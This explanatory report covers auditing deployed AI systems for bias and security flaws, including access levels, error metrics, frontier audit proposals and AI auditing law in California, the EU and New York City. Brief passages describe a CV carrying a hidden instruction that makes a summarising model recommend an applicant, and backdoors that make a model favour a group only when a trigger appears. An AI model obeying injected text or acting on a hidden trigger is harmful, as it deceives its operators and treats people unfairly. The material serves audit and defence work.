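# Auditing deployed AI systems for bias and security weaknesses

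## What is an audit of a deployed AI system?

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check against stated criteria that produces a record of findings. A deployed, or live, system is already in use, for example to rank job applicants, flag suspicious payments or answer questions from the public. Auditors check such systems for bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or points of view, and for security weaknesses, which let someone change what the system does.

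*Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, MIT Press, 2026) defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that bear on an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). The claim might be a vendor's accuracy figure, and the standard might be a discrimination law. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026), which applies to organisations of every kind, has a stricter definition that also requires the process to be independent and documented.

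Most of the vocabulary of auditing also comes from ISO. Audit criteria are the requirements to be met, audit evidence is verifiable information relevant to those criteria, and a finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria. The auditee is the organisation under audit. Suppose a bank buys a program that decides on loans. The criterion could be that men and women with similar finances get loans at similar rates, the evidence would be last year's decisions, and the finding might be that women got loans less often. The bank is the auditee even though it did not write the program.

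### Where the practice comes from

In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa traces AI audits to the 1960s, when social scientists began running "audit studies" to see whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. In the classic design, researchers sent out pairs of applicants who matched in everything but race and compared the replies. They needed no help from the employer. The name comes from financial auditing, which works differently because the company has to hand over its books. Most AI audits still resemble the discrimination studies, in that people outside the company probe the system, often without the company's consent.

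One of the earliest audits examined SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines developed for travel agents in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of the search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president replied, in Metaxa's paraphrase, that of course the system favoured American, since that was why the company had built it. The board eventually banned what it called "display bias". The rivals had evidence of the bias well before a rule prohibited it, and auditors of AI systems are often in the same position.

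Some of the people who wrote *Auditing AI* coined the phrase "algorithm audit" in 2014. In 2023, New York City brought in the first law requiring such audits, which applied to hiring tools.

Because of these mixed origins, researchers use the word "audit" differently. Metaxa describes an AI audit as one done without direct access to a system's internals, while other researchers consider that access the most important requirement for a good audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the technical examination and uses "assurance" for that examination plus a review of the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Diakopoulos would use "assurance" for a product team's checks on its own work. A reader of a document titled an "audit" therefore has to look at what the auditors did.

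### Benchmarks, red teams, monitoring and certificates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and search for inputs that make the system misbehave. *Audit Cards* (2025) classes both as evaluations, which auditors may run as part of an audit. The audit also requires judgement. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a test produces observations, and an auditor has to judge whether they are adequate for the claim. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its image classifier copes with bad conditions, and offer a test in which the classifier kept its accuracy on grainy pictures. An auditor who accepted this as evidence for the broader claim would be making a mistake that the score could not reveal, because the test did not cover other conditions, such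 as fog.

A second limitation of benchmarks is that developers usually know them in advance and can prepare their systems for them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in testing but exceeded them on the road. Red-teaming is harder to prepare for, but it is open-ended. Developers can use a list of successful attacks to decide what to repair, but not to determine whether the system meets a particular standard.

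Routine monitoring means watching a running system for errors, outages and changes in behaviour, and is usually done by the system's operator. Auditors use the resulting logs as evidence. Monitoring and auditing overlap, and increasingly so, because audit findings go out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that changes in the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use can make earlier results unrepresentative. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditing to become a continuous statistical check on whether a system is breaking its constraints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, includes some monitoring in its more demanding audits so that auditors can confirm that the company is really running the model they examined.

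A certificate is a formal statement that something meets a standard, and it often follows an audit. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and ISO/IEC (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certificate covers the management system, meaning the organisation's policies and processes. A company could legitimately hold this certificate and still run a hiring tool that treats older applicants unfairly.

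### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system has several parts, though people tend to speak of "the AI" as if it were one thing. For example, an assistant that helps hospital staff decide which patients to see first is built around a model, the component that learned from data. The hospital or its supplier has written standing instructions that set out the model's task. Data sources supply patient records and clinical guidelines. Ordinary software passes the records to the model, filters its answers and displays them. A doctor then reads the answer and acts on it or ignores it.

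A fault can enter at any of these points. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) gives two hospital examples. In the first, the connection that transmits patient records introduces formatting errors, which alter the output of a diagnostic model. In the second, one company's language model summarises the records and a separate program uses the summaries to predict risk, so an omission in a summary leads to an error in treatment. In both cases, the diagnostic or predictive model might pass every test its developer set.

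Davis and colleagues compare AI auditing with aviation auditing. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Incident analyses point to control software that went into service without adequate review and to pilots who lacked training in countering its errors, so the fault lay partly in the code and partly in how people interacted with it. Aviation auditors follow the rule that system-level faults require system-level tests. AI auditors mostly do not yet follow this rule. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. They also found researchers who claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only the model's performance.

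The review covers 58 documents selected from 4,259. About two-thirds of them propose a way to audit whole systems rather than apply an existing one, so the review is better evidence of what researchers recommend than of what auditors do.

However, testing only the finished product can miss weaknesses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the safeguards around a commercial model can hide what the underlying model can do. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, the system looks safe, but the tester learns little about what would happen if the filter failed. An auditor therefore needs to examine the whole system and, where possible, its individual components.

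### Who audits, and what they can see

In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff do the work. In a commissioned audit, the auditee or one of its customers hires outsiders. A third-party audit is done by people independent of both the developer and the user of the system, such as a regulator or a university group. ISO counts an audit done on an organisation's behalf as internal, even if outsiders do it, and calls a customer's audit of its supplier "second-party". How much independence matters, and who should pay for it, are questions about the quality of an audit more than its definition.

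Auditors also differ in how much of the system they can reach. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels that most later writers use:

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and study the outputs | Sees that the program refused an application |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as probabilities | Sees a score of 0.48 against a cut-off of 0.50 |
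| White-box | See all of the model's internals and train it further | Can trace how the model arrived at 0.48 |

White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have either kind of access without the other.

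An auditor's access tends to depend on their position. Vadlamani and colleagues report that access is typically white-box for internal teams, grey-box for trusted third-party auditors, white-box or grey-box for regulators, and only black-box for outside researchers and ordinary users.

"Grey-box" access has more than one meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating incidents, it means access to the logs, the instructions and the stores of documents that the system consults, but not to the model's internals. A company that rents its model from someone else normally has this kind of access. An auditor with grey-box access in Casper and colleagues' sense could be in nearly the opposite position, so readers of a report that mentions "grey-box access" need to know which sense it uses.

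### Bias and security weaknesses

Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania found an example of bias when it asked chatbots thousands of questions about abortion law and compared the answers with the actual law in each US state. Accuracy averaged around 78%, ranging from 44% for North Dakota to 99% for Vermont, and was generally much lower for states with more restrictions. Unlike in the SABRE case, this bias could arise without anyone intending it. The people who got worse information were also those whom a mistake about the law could harm most.

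Prompt injection is one example of a security weakness. Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to summarise CVs, and one applicant's file contains a hidden sentence telling the model to recommend that applicant. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the applicant has changed what the system does without modifying the model. The weakness arises because the system passes the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text to the model together.

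Someone can use a security weakness to introduce bias. A person who can tamper with a model can make it favour one party, supplier or group, and can make it do so only when a particular signal is present (a backdoor). The usual comparison of averages may then miss the bias. If a tool accepts 3,000 of 10,000 applicants from a group and tampering turns 20 refusals into acceptances, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 30.2%, which no one would notice. Even an auditor who finds a large gap between groups cannot tell from the gap alone whether it came from skewed training data or from sabotage, which need quite different remedies.

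### Three measures of error and attack

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a system wrongly flags. Suppose a detector scans 1,010 documents for hidden instructions, and 10 of them contain some. It flags 9 of those 10, along with 50 of the 1,000 clean documents. Its false positive rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, but only 9 of the 59 documents it flags contain hidden instructions. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can overwhelm the staff who have to check each flagged document.

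The false positive rate is also central to arguments about bias. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and argued that its false positive rates differed by race, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. A made-up example shows how both sides could be right. Take two groups of 100 people. In each, 60% of those labelled "high risk" go on to reoffend, and so do 20% of those labelled "low risk", so the labels mean the same thing in both groups. The tool labels 50 people high risk in group A and 20 in group B. In group A, 60 people do not reoffend, and 20 of them were labelled high risk,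 a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, 72 people do not reoffend, and 8 of them were labelled high risk, a rate of 11%. Auditors have to decide which of these comparisons is their criterion, preferably before they analyse the data.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. If 30 of 200 attempts work, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on the attackers' skill and on what the auditors counted as success. It is measured per attempt, but real attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

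AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises how well a detector separates two classes. Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which a score triggers an alarm. The curve plots the share of real cases caught against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. For a detector of tampering, the area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. If two tampered files score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean files score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the tampered file scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

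Even with a good AUROC, the operator still has to choose a cut-off. In this example, a cut-off of 0.8 produces no false alarms but misses one of the two tampered files, while a cut-off of 0.5 catches both but wrongly flags one in three clean files. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at the low false positive rates that a busy live system requires.

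## What should an audit examine, and who should carry it out?

Before auditors measure anything, they have to decide what to examine. Published frameworks largely cover the same eight items: the system's purpose, its training data, its performance for different groups, its security, the way people use it, records of changes, monitoring, and remedies for people it harms. They differ on how far an auditor may question the purpose, and on whether the audit should cover only the system or also the company behind it.

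### The eight items

*Auditing AI systems in practice*, a chapter in an EU-hosted guide to secure AI systems, gathers checklists from several bodies. PLOT4ai consists of 86 "threat cards", each with a question about the system and advice on dealing with it. The Bavarian data protection authority's checklist runs from the training of a model to its daily operation. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has a toolkit in which an organisation records each risk, the control for it, the person responsible and the risk that remains. Together with *Frontier AI Auditing*, these lead to questions like the following:

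| Item | Question for the auditor | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Is the task clear, and would something simpler than AI do? | PLOT4ai |
| Training data | Where did the data come from, and which groups are missing? | PLOT4ai, Bavarian checklist |
| Performance by group | Is the system as accurate for minorities as it is overall? | PLOT4ai |
| Security | Could an outsider tamper with the data or steal the model? | All of them |
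| Human use | Do the people overseeing the system know when to overrule it? | PLOT4ai |
| Change records | Is the version under audit the one in use? | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Monitoring | Who watches the system, and what happens when it fails? | PLOT4ai, Bavarian checklist |
| Remedies | Can people contest a decision and get it put right? | PLOT4ai |

The question about human use concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine gave it. A hospital that puts a doctor in charge of every decision still has no real check if the doctor approves whatever appears on the screen. PLOT4ai covers remedies for people whose data the system was not meant to collect. For example, if a fraud detector flags an address because of what one tenant did, the next tenant could suffer for it.

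These checklists mostly contain questions for an auditor to ask, without criteria for a good enough answer. PLOT4ai suggests measuring accuracy separately for minority groups but gives no figure for an acceptable gap, so two auditors could use the same card and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. The checklists are also written largely for an organisation's own engineers and privacy officers, whereas an outside auditor has to collect the answers and find evidence for them.

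*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses interviews to deal with the second problem. The method includes questions for each group involved, from the leaders responsible for a system to the communities it affects, and a rubric for grading the findings. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags business documents for a large company and on one that allocates housing assistance for a public agency, and they interviewed six experts about the method. Early results suggest that it can find problems particular to each system. The method reviews an organisation's processes as well as its system, which assumes that better processes lead to better systems. The researchers say that proving this would take long-term studies.

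### Why the objective belongs in scope

A 2019 study in *Science* examined a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for additional care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated high cost as a sign of need. But less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) cites the study's estimate that selecting patients by need would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

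An auditor who checked only the program's accuracy could have approved it. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the hospital will spend $8,000 on one next year and $5,000 on the other. Even if the program predicts both figures exactly, only the first patient gets extra help if it goes to everyone above $6,000. The fault is in the decision to predict cost, and an auditor who doesn't question that decision will not find it.

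Some frameworks do cover this decision. PLOT4ai's first card recommends discussing alternatives and trying ordinary data analysis before AI. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, includes a decision on whether to go ahead with a system, and that UNESCO's assessment covers whether the use of AI is justified. They complain that such provisions are scattered. Some are voluntary, some apply only to certain organisations, and others produce documents without giving anyone clear authority to challenge the purpose.

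They therefore propose adding a "power test" to existing assessments. Auditors would establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the consequences of errors, and who can contest a decision. On control, a public agency's contract should guarantee access to change logs and incident reports and specify whether the agency can leave the supplier without losing essential data. On benefits and errors, a welfare agency that saves money by automating its checks may have moved the work to claimants, who spend time gathering documents and appealing. Ragnedda and Ruiu worry about what they call "bias laundering", in which a political choice is turned into a technical target, the system passes an audit of that target, and the choice is then presented to the public with the audit's authority.

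Auditors need fixed criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for them to set their criteria in advance and suggests that they register their questions and measures before they know any results. Otherwise they could fit the standard to the findings, and nobody could compare one company's audit with another's. Competent auditors could disagree about whether a government should use AI to look for welfare fraud, which is a political question they have no special right to settle.

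Auditors can still apply much of the power test despite this objection, because they can turn it into fixed criteria. They can check whether records identify who chose the objective and which alternatives that person considered, or whether an applicant can reach an official with the power to change a decision. They can also compare a stand-in such as cost with the auditee's stated aim. In the health-care case, auditors could have compared how ill patients with the same score were. They could have reported the result without taking a political position, because the program's stated purpose was to find patients who needed more care.

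When an auditee openly states a harsh aim and the system serves it well, the criteria give auditors no basis for calling the result a failure. Auditors can still report who is harmed, but they would need a law or a published policy to find a failure.

### Auditing the company as well as the system

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal with nearly fifty contributors, and its lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. Several contributors work for bodies that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These bodies would gain work or influence if companies adopted the proposal.

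The proposal applies to developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available, and it concentrates on those that keep their model weights private. It does not cover a bank or hospital that only uses such a model, but the paper argues that an audit of the bank would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model.

Auditors would look at four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, for example to carry out cyberattacks. The second is unintended behaviour, such as an AI system permanently deleting critical files. The third, information security, covers sabotage and the theft of models or customer data. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each one, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and good industry practice.

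Brundage and the other contributors checked these four categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. Every incident that fell outside them either did not involve frontier AI or had not done very significant harm. But none of the categories mentions discrimination. An auditor could treat it as unintended behaviour, but a company might also pass a "frontier AI audit" without anyone having compared how its model treats men and women.

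The paper's main argument for auditing whole companies is that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. A company might have a well-controlled public chatbot and an internal tool with much broader permissions. It might change a filter after the test. Or it might protect its public product well but its model weights badly, so that someone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards.

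Auditors would also examine governance, including who can approve a release and whether staff skip required steps. They would examine computing hardware because a company that cannot account for how it used its computing power may have trained a model that the auditors do not know about.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, and the paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to make the difference explicit. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

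| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, plus a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, internal records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
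| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access, with unannounced inspections and tests of hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The most important division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that the company is not deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases in which auditors must assume that a determined and well-funded party is trying to cheat, as they might under a future AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

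The wording of an audit's conclusion should reflect the audit's level. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that the team had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The AAL-1 statement is much weaker, and the paper concedes that some other professions would not call AAL-1 work an audit.

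The paper calls AAL-1 access "black-box", even though auditors at that level would see logits, the raw scores behind a model's probabilities. Under the classification used earlier, access to logits counts as grey-box.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. It predicted that if someone invested in the necessary tools, AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027.

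### Access and disputes

Companies worry that an audit will leak their model weights or trade secrets, while auditors worry that the company will see their tests and train the model to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes secure test environments that protect both the company's secrets and the auditors' tests, with auditors working on company premises or on monitored devices where necessary. Companies already use similar arrangements in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files and stays out of decisions that the information could distort. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides during testing, though only on small systems outside production.

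Disagreements about access would go to an independent mediator, so that a company could not delay an audit by arguing over what the auditors may see. If a company refused access without adequate justification, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

If the company disagreed with the findings, it could correct factual errors in the draft report, supply evidence the auditors had missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions, but it would have no right to rewrite the conclusions. Its responses would go on record and, where appropriate, into the final report, so that readers could see the objections and the auditors' answers. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator could decide.

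These provisions depend on the company agreeing to an audit. When the paper appeared, participation was voluntary and evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access. An adverse inference is a weak threat to a company that can cancel the audit, unless customers, insurers or regulators insist on seeing the result.

### Who pays, who sets the questions, and who accredits the auditors

An auditor's fee should not depend on the result. Even then, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to illustrate the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

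Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. This threshold would be difficult to apply in frontier AI because there are few clients. An audit firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each. The paper calls for research into other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 it requires someone other than the auditee to pay.

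Finding independent auditors is also difficult because many of the people who understand frontier AI used to work for the companies being audited or hold shares in them. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not hold a direct stake in the company they audit, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. A recent employee could help with a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

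A company that sets the scope of an audit can determine its result, for instance by inviting auditors to test only its best-defended product. At the time of the paper, developers typically arranged assessments through confidential contracts and had substantial influence over their timing, scope and publication. The paper recommends that auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. It also calls for criteria fixed in advance, which is in tension with that flexibility. Auditors can do both if they keep the original criteria and report any later additions separately, so that readers can tell planned tests from follow-ups.

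The paper models accreditation on the US board that Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of public companies. A similar body for AI would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. This would give buyers some protection against firms that sell lenient audits.

### California's AB 1405 and SB 813

California took a first step towards accreditation on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Neither is fully operational yet.

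According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered. This is an audit of the controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law, so a university group that audits a hiring tool on its own initiative would probably not need to register.

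A registered auditor must give the auditee a signed report that sets out the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them. Where appropriate, the report must also suggest how to fix each deficiency. It must list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, along with any material gaps in access. These disclosures should make a narrow audit easier to recognise.

The law bars auditors from assessing their own work and from seeking a job with the auditee during the audit. They also cannot assign anyone who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the final version dropped this restriction, so an auditor could accept a job there the day after finishing. Licensed accountants can meet the independence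 rules by following their own profession's standards.

SB 813 creates a more selective status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The same agency must publish the requirements by 1 January 2028. The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organisations to accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. AB 1405 also allows reasonable payment for an audit. California thus still lets companies pay their own auditors, which *Frontier AI Auditing* would rule out at its higher levels.

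California has also left much of the choice of criteria to the auditors. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new commission write standards for assessing AI systems, according to a state Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission, although GovBuddy's summary still describes one. Applicants instead propose their own benchmarks and methods for the agency to consider.

The lack of agreed standards was one of the main objections to the legislation. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett, testifying for the California Chamber of Commerce against an earlier draft of AB 1405, warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality. The enacted version only partly addresses this. It directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but *Frontier AI Auditing* found that no sufficiently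 detailed standards existed for frontier systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

California's SB 813 states that it does not require companies to have their AI systems audited, and the duties in AB 1405 fall on the agency and the auditors. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest otherwise. Companies do have some incentive to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from a company's system, a court can treat an audit under SB 813's standards as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence.

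### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further and places duties on the organisations that make and use high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It excludes systems used only for national security. The Act provides for conformity assessments, which check a system against its requirements. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, these organisations must set out how they will use the system, identify the groups it affects, assess the risks, and arrange safeguards and redress. The Act encourages them to involve those groups "where appropriate" but does not generally require it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want participation to be mandatory for consequential public uses.

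Most of the high-risk duties no longer start on 2 August 2026, the date in the Act's original text, though many guides still give it. Ragnedda and Ruiu reported in August 2026 that a political agreement had postponed the requirements while officials completed the standards and guidance. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed latest start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The final dates may differ, so organisations should confirm them in the amended regulation.

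## What should be published about a deployed system?

Most people who rely on an audit see only what the auditor or the audited organization publishes. Suppose a bank announces that independent auditors found no significant bias in its loan program. To judge this claim, a reader would need to know who the auditors were, who paid them, which version they tested and when, and what the bank let them see. The reader would also need the method, the number of decisions examined, the approval rate for each group, any tests the program failed, and an indication of what the bank held back. An audit of 200 applications to last year's version could lead to the same announcement as an audit of 200,000 applications to the current one.

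### Audit cards

Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues turned questions like these into a checklist in *Audit Cards*, drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. Auditors can publish the completed card separately or include the same information in an existing report.

The researchers then used the checklist to score 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025. For each item, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

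| Item | What the report should state | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The version, the parts left out, and changes that would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How they did it | The methods, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see, and how much time and computing power they had | 0.35 |
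| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, conflicts of interest, and confidentiality agreements | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and where to send corrections | 1.10 |

The card also asks auditors to justify their choices and to state their assumptions and limitations. Assumptions scored only 0.56.

Only three of the 20 reports covered the selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts. Those three mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison and included little about the main audit team. None specified what would make its findings obsolete, so a reader who learned that the developer had since retrained the model would have to guess whether the results still applied.

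The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a bad audit could score well. A report would get full marks for review if its writers disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. In most of the 20 reports, developers described their own models, so the survey provides less evidence about third-party audits.

*Audit Cards* leaves methodological details to more specialised guides because these details depend on the kind of test. For a bias audit, the numbers for each group matter most. New York City has required employers to publish these numbers since 2023, so it provides a test case for compulsory disclosure.

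### What New York City employers must post

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), if the tool selects candidates, the summary gives the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores candidates, the summary gives the share of each group that scored above the median. It also gives each group's "impact ratio", which is the group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8,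 which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and comply, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they don't have to examine age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

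### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer, and found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one might need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance," in which outsiders can count the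 employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, but auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, and possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Some of their clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining could be rational, because a low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, while the penalty for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

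Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier result than it looks, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%.

The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 in 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge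 that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

Many summaries also lacked basic facts. The law requires employers to give the date they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits. In 62%, they could not tell which job the tool was for. Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real decisions, and some generated applicants' scores at random, so those audits did not measure how the tool treats people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

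### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but few people managed to make one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

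The department had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, some concerning the auditors' independence or methods. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But an agency that waits for complaints and rarely receives them would see little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

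Enforcement may now be getting stricter. The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since early 2026, and it has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a public study of how such tools affect employees.

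### Public registers of government AI

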